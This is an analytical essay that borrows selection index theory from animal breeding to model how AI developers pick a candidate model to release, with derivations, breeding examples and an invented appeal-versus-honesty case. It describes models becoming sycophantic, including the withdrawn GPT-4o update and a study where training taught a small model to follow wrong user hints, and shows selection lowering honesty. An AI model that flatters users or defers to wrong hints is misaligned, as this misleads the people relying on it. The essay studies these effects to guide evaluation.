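# Selection Index Theory from Animal Breeding and the Choice of Which AI Model to Ship

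## How breeders choose parents and how developers choose a model to ship

Selective breeding is the practice of choosing which animals become parents so that the next generation suits the breeder's purposes better than the last. A dairy breeder wants cows that give a lot of milk, conceive on time and last several years in the herd, but the cow that gives the most milk may do poorly on the other two. Breeders handle this with a selection index. They measure several qualities, multiply each measurement by a weight, add up the results and rank the animals by the total.

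AI developers face a similar choice. Before a release, a developer has one or more trained versions it could ship (candidate models), along with test results on qualities such as coding ability, safety and how well users like the answers. A new version can beat the current one on some of these and do worse on others. As in breeding, a quality that nobody measures, or that carries too little weight, can get worse while the weighted total goes up. This can be called "hidden deterioration", and the question is which ways of weighting scores prevent it.

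The comparison is analytical. Developers do not report using a selection index to make launch decisions, and the argument below does not assume that they do.

### A cow's record and her breeding value

A trait is a quality that varies among the candidates, such as milk yield. The breeder observes an animal's score on that trait, such as the pounds of milk a cow gives in a season. Geneticists call this score the phenotype. Part of a high score comes from the cow's genes. The rest comes from feed, housing, luck and measurement error, which her calves don't inherit. The part that carries over to offspring is her breeding value, or more generally her true merit. The breeder can't observe it directly and has to estimate it from the score.

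Heritability links the two. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from gene effects passed from one generation to the next. Cassell, in *Using Heritability for Genetic Improvement*, a guide for dairy farmers, gives the example of a young Holstein cow whose record projects 4,000 pounds more milk than the cows she grew up with. The heritability of milk yield in Holsteins is about 0.30, so the best simple estimate of her breeding value is 0.30 × 4,000 = 1,200 pounds above average. If the heritability were 0.10, the same record would justify an estimate of only 400 pounds. (Real evaluations also use the records of relatives, but the discount works the same way.)

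Cassell stresses that a heritability applies only to one trait, measured in one way, in one population at one time. Heritability rises when farms standardise feeding and milking, because less of the variation between cows then comes from their surroundings.

The same discount governs what happens to a whole herd. Breeders predict the response to selection on a single trait with a short equation:

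$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$, the selection differential, is the chosen parents' average score minus the average of the herd they came from, $h^2$ is the heritability, and $R$ is the expected change in the next generation's average. In an example from Macmillan's *Predicting the Response to Selection*, the herd averages 80 litres and the farmer breeds from cows that average 120, so $S$ = 40. With Cassell's heritability of 0.30, $R$ = 12, and the daughters should average 92 litres, 28 below the parents' average.

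That calculation assumes the bulls are as far above average as the cows. If the same cows were mated to average bulls, $S$ would be 20 and the response would be 6 litres.

To compare how strongly different programmes select, breeders divide $S$ by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives the selection intensity, $i$. If the scores follow a bell curve, $i$ depends only on the fraction of animals the breeder keeps. The open textbook chapter *The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response* lists 0.80 for keeping the best half, 1.76 for the best tenth and 2.67 for the best hundredth. Picking fewer parents brings more progress, with diminishing returns, but reduces the population's genetic diversity.

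The breeder then multiplies the intensity by the accuracy of selection, which is the correlation between the breeder's estimate and the true merit. When the breeder has only the animal's own record, accuracy is the square root of heritability. The chapter compares two traits in broiler chickens. Body weight at 42 days has a heritability of 0.40 and so an accuracy of 0.63, while leg soundness has a heritability of 0.22 and an accuracy of 0.47. A breeder who kept the best 5 per cent of birds ($i$ = 2.06) on weight alone would raise weight by about 1.3 standard deviations of true merit per generation. Selecting at the same intensity on legs alone would improve leg soundness by just under 1 standard deviation.

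A trait's heritability does not determine its economic value. Cassell puts the heritabilities of fertility, health and survival traits in dairy cattle below 0.15, against roughly 0.15 to 0.40 for production traits like milk yield, and notes that some traits with low heritability have high economic value. This can contribute to hidden deterioration, because a breeder who follows the clearest signals will tend to neglect fertility and health even if she values them highly.

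### Traits that move together

Neglecting a trait does more harm because the trait usually changes even when nobody selects on it. Many genes affect more than one trait, so the true merits of two traits tend to vary together across a population. The genetic correlation measures how strongly they do, on a scale from −1 to 1. When breeders select on one trait, any trait genetically correlated with it also changes, which they call the correlated response.

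There is a simple rule for its size when selection acts on one trait alone. Measure each trait in standard deviations of its own true merit. The correlated response is then the direct response multiplied by the genetic correlation:

$$\frac{CR_Y}{\sigma_Y} = r_G \, \frac{R_X}{\sigma_X}$$

where $X$ is the trait under selection, $Y$ is the other trait, $r_G$ is their genetic correlation and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation of true merit.

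In Cassell's figures for Holsteins, yields of milk, fat and protein have genetic correlations of 0.65 to 0.90 with one another, so a breeder who selects for milk gets most of a matching gain in fat and protein without selecting for them. Each yield has a correlation of −0.20 with a combined udder score, so if selection raises milk yield by one standard deviation, the udder score should fall by 0.2 standard deviations.

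Cassell's rule of thumb is that correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 have little effect. I read this as applying to one or two rounds of selection, because the effect of a weak correlation adds up over generations. If a correlation of −0.2 held throughout, five standard deviations of progress in milk would lower the udder score by one standard deviation. Cassell attributes the deeper udders and more widely spaced front teats of high-producing cows to correlated response, as well as the larger appetite of modern cows compared with those of 40 years earlier.

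So a breeder needs to know what each trait is worth. The economic weight of a trait is the value of one extra unit of its true merit, with every other trait held constant. The course notes *Breeding Objectives* (Gibson, 2005) work this out for a simplified sheep farm where each lamb brings in $15 after costs and wool sells at a net $3 per kilogram. One more lamb weaned per ewe is therefore worth $15, and one more kilogram of fleece is worth $3. The breeding objective is the sum of an animal's true merits, each multiplied by its economic weight. The selection index is the breeder's best estimate of that sum from the scores she has. Its weights usually differ from the economic weights, for reasons that require the formula to explain.

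Gibson explains that a trait belongs in the objective if it contributes to the goal, even if nobody records it, but only recorded traits can enter the index. Gibson also warns that leaving fertility and health out of the objective could lead breeders to overestimate the benefit of higher yield.

### How a model reaches launch

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then adjusts its behaviour in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is probably the fullest public description of what happens next. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The company had released five major updates to that model in about a year.

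Each update began as separate changes to training. Staff tested many of these independently and then combined them into a single candidate. In post-training, the model first learned from a broad set of good responses written by people or other models. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote responses, a set of reward signals rated them, and training made the higher-rated kind more likely. A reward signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, safe, or liked by users. OpenAI wrote that the signals and "their relative weighting" shape the resulting behaviour.

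A company therefore uses weights twice, first to help shape the candidate model and then to judge its results when deciding whether to ship it. A breeder mainly faces the second task, because she can choose among calves but cannot adjust one.

As of May 2025 a candidate went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI described these as a proxy for how useful the model would be to its users.
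- Spot checks and expert testing. Experienced staff spent a good deal of time talking to the candidate and judged whether it felt helpful, respectful and in line with the company's written principles. Inside the company these went by the name "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations, which the candidate had to pass. They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and also covered questions on subjects like suicide and health. For the most capable models OpenAI added tests for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company try to provoke failures.
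- A small A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The four checks produce different kinds of information. Offline evaluations and A/B tests yield numbers that a developer could put straight into a weighted sum, while expert testing yields opinions. The blocking safety evaluations set minimum standards, and a candidate that fails one does not ship, however well it does elsewhere. OpenAI also evaluated hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it used those scores more to track progress than to block a launch, and they had no fixed role in the decision. People made the decision after looking at all four kinds of result, and OpenAI gave no formula for combining them.

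Selection is also stronger when there are more candidates. If a developer compares one new version with the model already in service, and either is equally likely to be truly better, the higher scorer averages only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean of the distribution both come from. For the best of five candidates, the figure is 1.16, about what a breeder achieves by keeping the top 30 per cent of a large herd. A single launch involves only mild selection, but the effect could become strong over a year of updates that each build on earlier choices.

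### What corresponds to what

| Concept | In breeding | In a model launch |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | An animal that could become a parent | A trained version that the developer could ship |
| Score | The phenotype, such as a season's milk record | A result on an evaluation or in an A/B test |
| True merit | The breeding value, which carries over to offspring | The quality that carries over to real use |
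| Reliability | Heritability, for an animal's own record | The share of score differences that reflects real use |
| Economic weight | Profit from one unit of true merit | How much one unit of the quality matters to the developer |
| Minimum standard | An independent culling level | A launch-blocking evaluation |

The rows on true merit and reliability matter most. As an invented example, suppose a candidate beats the current model by 4 points on a coding test, but only half of the variation among candidates on that test reflects differences users would meet in practice. The sensible forecast is then a gain of 2 points, by the same arithmetic that cut the cow's 4,000 pounds to 1,200. A developer would have to estimate the reliability of each of its tests. Cassell's point about heritability should apply to these estimates, so each would hold only for one test and one set of candidates and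 could go out of date.

The row on economic weights leaves out the question of whose benefit counts. Gibson asks whose profit a breeding programme is supposed to maximise (the farmer's, the breeding company's, the processor's or the consumer's), and observes that competition eventually passes much of the farmer's gain to everyone further down the line. For an AI model, the people whose interests might count include the developer, its users and people who never use the product. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that people selecting AI systems under competition choose whatever the pressures on them reward, which may be far from what they would ideally choose. This claim is theoretical and may be too strong, but it is a good reason to infer a developer's weights from the launches it approves as well as from the priorities it announces.

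### Nearby published work

No published work appears to apply the selection index to the choice among candidate models. Several papers come close from different sides.

Ordinary software companies have the practice most similar to breeders'. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) describes linear combinations of test metrics that the social media company ShareChat uses to make product decisions. These combinations have the form of an index, but the method picks their weights for statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real difference. A breeder would also want to know what each metric is worth. A team at Twitter instead used explicit shipping criteria, and *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (2022) applies a simplified version of them to 263 past experiments that each tracked all 15 required metrics.

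Other papers apply the genetics to AI, but not to the launch decision. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own pictures and used the theory of selection on measurable traits to explain how the pictures drifted and degraded. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) is about what a model inherits when developers merge several parent models or train it on their outputs. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats training recipes as the population and proves that selection shifts the average of a recipe trait by the covariance between that trait and the recipe's success, divided by average success. This is closer to a sequence of launches, but it covers one trait at a time and has no index weights.

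The closest relative is a study of training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare their results with the fox-breeding experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, and within a few generations his foxes also had floppy ears, spotted coats and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues show that an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970, describes the same kind of side effect in reinforcement learning. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two terms:

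$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $s$ is an individual's trait score and $\omega$ is the factor by which its share of the population grows or shrinks. The covariance is the effect of selection, and the second term is the effect of transmission, meaning changes in the trait between parent and offspring. In the milking herd above, selection contributes +40 litres and transmission −28, for a total of +12, as $R = h^2S$ predicts.

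In their application, the population is the set of responses one model might give. A flattering response is just as flattering after a training step as before it, so for traits that an observer can judge from the text alone, transmission is zero and the whole effect of selection carries over, as if heritability were 1.

They tested this on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When the hints were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or absent, changing the hint had almost no effect. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so only a hint that is right more often than that is worth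 following. The equation's estimate of the change in this deference came within 0.033 of the measured value in every condition. Training produced deference because it was correlated with being right, even though nobody had rewarded it. This was a single toy task and a very small model by current standards.

Soubki and colleagues call the equation a method of accounting. It attributes a change after it happens but cannot forecast the rest of a training run. Breeders can forecast because they assume that heritabilities and genetic correlations stay roughly constant for a while. Soubki and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, a remedy in which a penalty proportional to the score on the unwanted trait is subtracted from the reward. The result is a selection index with two traits and one negative weight.

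## Theory: how a selection index sets its weights

Selection index theory gives a formula for the weight on each test result in a weighted sum, including the size of any penalty on an unwanted trait. The formula uses the value of each trait and how the scores vary with one another and with the true merits behind them. The same calculation predicts how much each trait will change under selection, including traits given no weight.

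### Smith's wheat and Hazel's pigs

The formula began in wheat breeding. Early in a programme, breeders pick plants by features they can see, such as the size of the ears as a sign of yield or the flintiness of the grain as a sign of protein. Smith (1936), in *A Discriminant Function for Plant Selection*, pointed out that they usually don't know how much weight to give each feature. He adapted a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher had designed for telling species apart to find the weighted sum of observable features that best indicates the "genetic value" of a plant line.

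*The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, 2022) describes an index by Pearl and Surface that combined scores before Smith's did. They left the multipliers to the breeder's judgement, whereas Smith calculated them.

Hazel (1943), in *The Genetic Basis for Constructing Selection Indexes*, extended the method to animals. A wheat line reproduces itself, so farmers grow the same line the breeder selected. Kempthorne and Nordskog (1959), in *Restricted Selection Indices*, remark that Smith's argument therefore needs essentially no genetic theory. But a pig passes on only half its breeding value to each offspring, so Hazel had to bring in the correlations between breeding values and observed scores. Lin (1978) credits him with a method for estimating the genetic variances and covariances, and with defining the breeding objective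 the index is meant to predict. Hazel built three indexes from records of an Iowa pig herd between 1937 and 1940 and compared their efficiency.

A model launch is closer to Smith's case than to Hazel's because the developer ships the chosen candidate itself. The formula doesn't require genes, but it does require that scores and true merits vary together in a way the developer can estimate.

### Deriving the index weights

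Write $g_1, g_2, \dots$ for a candidate's true merits and $X_1, X_2, \dots$ for its scores, all as differences from the average candidate. The breeding objective is

$$H = v_1g_1 + v_2g_2 + \dots = \mathbf{v}'\mathbf{g}$$

and the selection index is

$$I = b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots = \mathbf{b}'\mathbf{X}.$$

A bold letter stands for a list of numbers, and $\mathbf{v}'\mathbf{g}$ means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the products. The breeder knows the economic weights $\mathbf{v}$ and the scores $\mathbf{X}$ but never sees $\mathbf{g}$. She wants the index weights $\mathbf{b}$ that make $I$ the best available guess at $H$.

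The calculation uses two tables of covariances. A covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, in their own units, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, the square of its standard deviation. The table $\mathbf{P}$ holds the covariances among the scores. The table $\mathbf{G}$ holds the covariances between scores and true merits, with a row for each score and a column for each trait in the objective. If measurement errors are uncorrelated with true merits, the entry in $\mathbf{G}$ for a trait and its own score is the variance of the true merit, and the entry for a trait and another trait's score is the covariance between the two true merits.

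For any choice of weights, the average squared error of the guess is

$$E\left[(H-I)^2\right] = \mathbf{v}'\mathbf{C}\mathbf{v} - 2\,\mathbf{b}'\mathbf{G}\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{b}'\mathbf{P}\mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{C}$ holds the covariances among the true merits. The first term is the variance of $H$ and doesn't depend on $\mathbf{b}$. Differentiating the other two with respect to each index weight and setting the result to zero gives

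$$\mathbf{P}\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{G}\mathbf{v}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbf{b} = \mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{G}\mathbf{v}.$$

This is the Smith–Hazel index. With two traits the matrix equation is a pair of ordinary equations:

$$P_{11}b_1 + P_{12}b_2 = G_{11}v_1 + G_{12}v_2$$
$$P_{21}b_1 + P_{22}b_2 = G_{21}v_1 + G_{22}v_2$$

The left side of the first line is score 1's covariance with the index, and the right side is its covariance with the objective. So the best index is the one that has the same covariance with each score as the objective does.

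The same weights also give the highest correlation with $H$ of any weighted sum of the scores. Doubling all the weights would leave the ranking unchanged. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa explain that if scores and true merits follow a joint normal distribution, the index is the expected value of $H$ given the scores, so no more complicated rule could predict $H$ better.

When the traits are uncorrelated and so are the errors, each index weight is the economic weight multiplied by the reliability of the score. A trait with a reliability of 0.1 gets a tenth of its economic weight. The same discount reduced the cow's 4,000 extra pounds of milk to 1,200. When traits are correlated, each score is also evidence about the other traits, so the index weights can differ greatly from the economic weights and even have the opposite sign.

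The formula needs 8 numbers for two traits and 120 for ten. Hazel listed them as the economic value, standard deviation and heritability of each trait, and two correlations for each pair of traits, one between the scores and one between the breeding values. Most of them are estimates, and errors in $\mathbf{P}$ and $\mathbf{G}$ cause errors in the weights.

### Predicting how each trait will change

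The equation $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{G}\mathbf{v}$ has a convenient consequence. The covariance between the index and the objective, $\mathbf{b}'\mathbf{G}\mathbf{v}$, equals $\mathbf{b}'\mathbf{P}\mathbf{b}$, which is the variance of the index. The accuracy of the index, meaning its correlation with the objective, is therefore a ratio of two standard deviations:

$$r_{IH} = \frac{\sigma_I}{\sigma_H}$$

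The expected gain in the objective from one round of selection is the selection intensity times the standard deviation of the index, $i\,\sigma_I$. But this total can hide losses on particular traits, and for those there is a second formula. The expected response of trait $j$ is

$$R_j = \frac{i\,\mathbf{b}'\mathbf{G}_j}{\sigma_I},$$

where $\mathbf{G}_j$ is the column of $\mathbf{G}$ that belongs to trait $j$. The product $\mathbf{b}'\mathbf{G}_j$ is the covariance between the index and the true merit of that trait. Dividing by $\sigma_I$ gives the change in the trait for each standard deviation of selection on the index. If the index contains a single score, this reduces to the earlier rule for correlated response.

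The economic weight of trait $j$ affects the result only through $\mathbf{b}$. A trait with no economic weight and no index weight still has a column in $\mathbf{G}$, which holds the covariances between its true merit and the scores the index uses. Selection will change the trait unless those covariances cancel out, so a breeder who gives it zero weight is accepting whatever change the correlations cause.

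### Cattle that eat more

van der Werf (2005), in *Genetic change of multiple traits*, works the formula through for beef cattle. The traits are weight at weaning and feed intake, in kilograms a day. Weight has a heritability of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 17 kg, and feed intake has a heritability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 2 kg. Their genetic correlation is 0.5, and their scores correlate at 0.2. The farmer wants heavier calves and lower feed bills, so the correlation is unfavourable. All the responses below are for a selection intensity of 1, which corresponds to breeding from the best 38 per cent.

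Suppose first that the farmer cares only about weight but has records of both traits. The index is 0.38 × weight + 0.69 × feed intake. Feed intake has no economic value here, but it gets a positive index weight because animals that eat more tend to carry genes for being heavy. Adding the feed intake record to the weight record raises the gain in weight from 6.80 to 6.93 kg and the rise in feed intake from 0.32 to 0.40 kg a day. So including a trait's record in the index without giving the trait an economic value can make its correlated response worse.

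If a kilogram of weight is worth $1 and a daily kilogram of feed costs $4, the index becomes 0.331 × weight − 0.218 × feed intake. Feed intake counts far less relative to weight than the economic weights of 1 and −4 would suggest. The index has a standard deviation of $5.55 and the objective has one of $9.41, so the accuracy is 0.59. Weight rises by 6.68 kg, and feed intake also rises, by 0.28 kg a day, despite its negative coefficient. The total gain is 6.68 − 4 × 0.28, or $5.55 within rounding, as the formula for the gain in the objective predicts.

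Van der Werf then varies the price of feed while keeping weight at $1:

| Economic weight on feed intake | Change in weight (kg) | Change in feed intake (kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6.93 | +0.40 |
| −1 | +6.92 | +0.38 |
| −4 | +6.68 | +0.28 |
| −8 | +5.42 | +0.08 |
| −10 | +4.29 | −0.05 |
| −20 | −0.93 | −0.43 |

Feed intake first falls at an economic weight of −10. If feed costs $4 but the farmer uses the index for −10, the gain is worth 4.29 + 4 × 0.05 = $4.49 instead of $5.55, so the farmer gives up about a fifth of the value to prevent a small increase in appetite. Van der Werf regards even −4 as very high and suggests −0.5 as more realistic. At −0.5 the index weight on feed intake would be positive, and the farmer would favour heavy eaters. On these figures, the index weight turns negative only when the economic weight is beyond about −3.

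I don't think this is a defect in the method. The objective is a sum, so a gain in one trait can offset a loss in another, and here the extra weight is worth more than the extra feed costs. Crossa, Cerón-Rojas and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Evaluating the effectiveness of selection indices and their genomic prediction* as a main characteristic of Smith's index, which keeps an individual with very high merit in one trait despite inferior merit in others. A breeder who can't accept the loss, however large the gain in other traits, doesn't have a linear objective and also needs a minimum standard or a restricted index.

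The best direction is also very sensitive to prices when the correlation is unfavourable. Van der Werf draws the possible responses of two traits as an ellipse, which narrows as the correlation strengthens. The best response is the point where a line of equal profit just touches the ellipse. In Merino sheep, heavier fleeces tend to have coarser fibres, and he notes that quite realistic changes in the price ratio can move the optimum from more wool of the same fineness to finer wool at the same fleece weight.

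### Correcting the scores before weighting them

The breeder can split the calculation into two steps. She first estimates the true merit of every trait from all the scores together, then combines the estimates. The joint estimates are

$$\hat{\mathbf{g}} = \mathbf{G}'\mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{X},$$

and multiplying them by the economic weights gives

$$\mathbf{v}'\hat{\mathbf{g}} = \mathbf{v}'\mathbf{G}'\mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{X} = \mathbf{b}'\mathbf{X} = I.$$

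This is the same index as before. The first step has already corrected for noise and correlation, so the right weights on the corrected estimates are the economic weights ($\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{v}$). Modern breeding programmes work this way, usually with a statistical procedure called best linear unbiased prediction. van der Werf finds that farmers understand this approach more easily than the one-step index.

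The split has a practical advantage when some candidates have more data than others. Raw scores need a different set of index weights for each amount of data, but corrected estimates can all use the same weights, because the correction has already pulled poorly measured candidates harder towards the average. The split would also let a developer's staff argue about how much honesty matters without having to argue at the same time about how noisy the honesty test is.

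The breeder must correct the scores jointly. If each score is adjusted for its own reliability and the others are ignored, the economic weights are no longer the right weights for the results. A joint correction can improve accuracy considerably for a noisy trait. Van der Werf reports calculations by Thompson and Meyer for a trait with a heritability of 0.1, assessed alongside one with a heritability of 0.5. If the true merits correlate at 0.5 and the non-genetic influences at −0.5, the joint estimate is 70 per cent more accurate than the separate one. If both correlations are 0.5, the gain is 25 per cent. If the heritabilities are also equal, there is no gain, because the second score then provides no information about how much of the first is genetic.

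### Appeal and honesty in an invented example

Take a developer that scores its candidate models on two traits. One is appeal, meaning how much users like the answers, and the other is honesty. The numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves:

- The true merits each have a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at −0.5, so the more appealing candidates tend to be less honest.
- The developer values the two equally, so both economic weights are 1.
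- The appeal score has a reliability of 0.8 and the honesty score a reliability of 0.2, with uncorrelated errors.

A true variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8 imply a score variance of 1/0.8 = 1.25. For honesty the score variance is 1/0.2 = 5. The two tables, with appeal first, are

$$\mathbf{P} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{G} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

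The formula gives weights of 0.458 on the appeal score and 0.146 on the honesty score, a ratio of about three to one, although the developer values the two traits equally. The standard deviation is 0.55 for the index and 1 for the objective, so the accuracy of the index is also 0.55.

The next table gives the expected change in true merit, relative to the average candidate, under this index and some simpler rules at a selection intensity of 1.

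| Rule for ranking candidates | Appeal | Honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal score alone | +0.89 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Honesty score alone | −0.22 | +0.45 | 0.22 |
| Raw scores, added | +0.22 | +0.22 | 0.44 |
| Each score corrected for its own reliability, then added | +0.76 | −0.22 | 0.55 |
| Each score divided by its standard deviation, then added | +0.53 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Optimal index | +0.70 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
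| Optimal index, if honesty had a reliability of 0.8 | +0.41 | +0.41 | 0.82 |

Selecting on appeal alone lowers honesty by 0.45, a correlated response in a trait with zero weight. The optimal index cuts the loss to 0.15. Honesty still declines even though the developer values it as much as appeal, tests for it, and uses the best possible weights. Van der Werf likewise warns breeders that the index with the greatest total gain may lower a trait they wanted to raise.

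For the best of ten candidates the selection intensity is 1.54, so every figure in the table grows by that factor. The optimal index then picks a candidate whose appeal is 1.08 above average and whose honesty is 0.23 below. (The comparison is with the average of the ten. If training has made all ten more honest than the model in service, the winner may still be an improvement on it.)

The developer's test results would show equal gains in appeal and honesty even though true honesty had fallen. Because $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{G}\mathbf{v}$, the chosen candidate's expected scores are $i\,\mathbf{G}\mathbf{v}/\sigma_I$, which is +0.91 on both tests at an intensity of 1 and +1.40 on both with ten candidates. Selection favours candidates that were lucky on the noisy honesty test, and that luck accounts for more than all of the apparent gain in honesty. A fresh honesty test of the winner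 would be centred on the true value, −0.23. But the error on a single test has a standard deviation of 2, so one retest would seldom show whether honesty had fallen.

The index gives the honesty score so little weight because the appeal score is a better guide to a candidate's honesty. The best estimate of honesty from both scores is −0.33 times the appeal score plus 0.17 times the honesty score. A candidate that scores one point above average on both tests therefore has an estimated honesty of −0.17, slightly below average.

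Better measurement is therefore valuable. With a reliability of 0.8 on both tests, the optimal index raises both traits by 0.41, and the total gain is about 50% larger. Even a modest improvement would help, since in this example honesty declines only while the reliability of its test is below one third. Averaging two tests with independent errors would raise the reliability to one third, and averaging sixteen would raise it to 0.8. Breeders similarly measure offspring when a trait has low heritability. In van der Werf's figures for a heritability of 0.10, an animal's own record gives an accuracy of 0.32, and the records of 100 offspring give 0.85. Averaging reduces only errors that differ from test to test, so it won't reveal a kind of dishonesty that every test misses.

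The two rules that add both scores without correcting for reliability hold honesty steady or raise it, but this is not a good reason to ignore reliability. Adding the raw scores gives honesty too much influence because a noisy score has a wide spread, and the total gain falls slightly below that of selecting on appeal alone. Dividing each score by its standard deviation, a common way to put tests on one scale, loses little total gain here (0.53 against 0.55). Togashi, Adachi and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of selection index coefficients that ignore reliability on economic weights*, studied the equivalent habit among cattle breeders, who often put economic weights directly on standardised estimates. They found that it exaggerates the response of the less accurately measured traits, shrinks the response of the others and delays overall improvement. A developer who prefers the result for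 honesty would do better to give honesty a higher economic weight openly, because the benefit from ignoring reliability lasts only as long as the test stays noisy in the same proportion.

If honesty had an economic weight of 1.25 and appeal a weight of 1, the optimal index would leave honesty unchanged and raise appeal by 0.53. If honesty's weight were 0.75 instead, honesty would fall by 0.28. So the direction of change in honesty depends on an economic weight that few developers could justify to within 25 per cent.

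Breeders also have trouble setting economic weights, which vary with time and place, and Cerón-Rojas and Crossa note that no general method exists for assigning them. The eigen selection index needs no economic weights. It takes its index weights from the leading eigenvector of $\mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{C}$, which gives the combination of scores with the highest heritability, so it favours whatever the tests measure best, regardless of what matters. Crossa and colleagues compared it with Smith's index on four traits in rice. They found that Smith's index did best on response and accuracy, while genomic models predicted the eigen index more accurately. In the invented example, the eigen method (with its sign set to favour appeal) would put a small negative weight on the honesty score, raise appeal by 0.90 and lower honesty by 0.47. That is slightly worse for honesty than selecting on appeal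 alone.

The opposite problem arises when a developer values honesty but has no test for it. van der Werf shows how to handle this with cattle. If the farmer records only weight, each extra kilogram of genetic merit for weight brings about 0.047 kg more feed a day. At $4 that costs $0.19, so the farmer should count a kilogram of weight as worth $0.81 instead of $1. Multiplying every animal's weight by 0.81 doesn't change their ranking.

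The same happens with the models. Each point of appeal comes, on average, with half a point less honesty, so its net value falls from 1 to 0.5. The developer still ranks the candidates exactly as it would on appeal alone, and honesty falls by the full 0.45 for each unit of intensity. The order would change only if honesty were worth more than twice as much as appeal, and it would then reverse completely, putting the least appealing candidate first. If the developer had several scores, this kind of adjustment could shift weight away from the ones that tend to go with dishonesty. But nobody could know the correlation of −0.5 without having measured honesty in some set of candidates.

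## Theory: minimum standards, fixed traits and selecting one trait at a time

An index needs an economic weight for every trait and a table of covariances. A breeder who has neither can use simpler rules. With minimum standards, she sets a floor for each trait and discards any animal that falls below any of them. With tandem selection, she works on one trait until it is good enough and then moves to the next. A plant-breeding textbook from Iowa State University also lists multistage selection, in which breeders judge different traits at different stages of a variety's development.

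Minimum standards can save money, because an animal that fails a cheap test need not take an expensive one. Young (1961), in *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*, points out that the method with the largest genetic gain may not be the best when cost and labour are counted. Breeders therefore need to know how much gain they would lose by using a simpler method.

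### How much the simpler rules lose

Hazel and his colleague Jay Lush made the first comparison in 1942, for traits that were independent of one another and had the same heritability, variance and economic weight. They found the index most efficient and tandem selection least, with minimum standards in between. Young extended the comparison to traits that differ. He gave each trait an importance,

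$$\lambda_j = v_j \, h_j^2 \, \sigma_{X_j},$$

which is its economic weight times its heritability times the standard deviation of its scores. If the traits are uncorrelated, a breeder who selects on trait $j$ alone gains $i\lambda_j$ in one generation, and a breeder who uses the index gains

$$i\sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2}.$$

With $n$ equally important traits, index selection gains $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as tandem selection, or 41 per cent more for two traits and twice as much for four.

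Minimum standards do worse than the index because they allow only weak selection on each trait. A breeder who has to keep a tenth of her animals and sets equally strict standards on eight independent traits can reject only a quarter of them on each trait, since 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.1. A minimum standard also gives no credit for exceeding it, so an animal that narrowly misses on one trait is rejected even if it is outstanding on the rest.

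Young's figures for two uncorrelated traits show how far the index is ahead:

| Importance of one trait relative to the other | Index over one trait at a time | Index over minimum standards, keeping 80% | Index over minimum standards, keeping 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 41% | 19% | 9% |
| Twice | 12% | 11% | 7% |
| Three times | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Four times | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The differences between the methods shrink quickly as one trait comes to dominate. Minimum standards also come closer to the index in efficiency when selection is intense. Young concluded that the index is never less efficient than minimum standards, and that minimum standards are never less efficient than selecting one trait at a time, though in some cases the methods are equally efficient. Finney (1962), in *Genetic gains under three methods of selection*, noted that the figures for selecting one trait at a time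 are generous, because Young assumed that the breeder picks the trait with the largest gain. A breeder who knows little about her traits should expect only the average gain over all of them.

The table gives the most efficient minimum standards, which become very lax on the less important trait as the gap in importance grows. A breeder keeping a tenth of her animals should pass the best 32 per cent on each trait if the two are equally important. If one is twice as important, she should pass 14 per cent on that trait and 71 per cent on the other. If it is three times as important, she should pass 11 and 91 per cent.

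A trait's importance depends on how reliably it is measured as well as on its value, because $\lambda_j$ is also the economic weight times the standard deviation of true merit times the square root of reliability. In the invented example, the developer values appeal and honesty equally, but appeal has an importance of 0.89 and honesty only 0.45, because the honesty test has a reliability of 0.2. A developer who chose floors purely for efficiency would therefore set the laxest ones on the qualities it measures worst. That seems a bad way to choose a safety standard, and it follows from the assumption that gains elsewhere can offset any loss.

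Correlation between the scores changes the comparison too. For two equally important traits with equal heritabilities, Young found that the index beats tandem selection by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r_P}},$$

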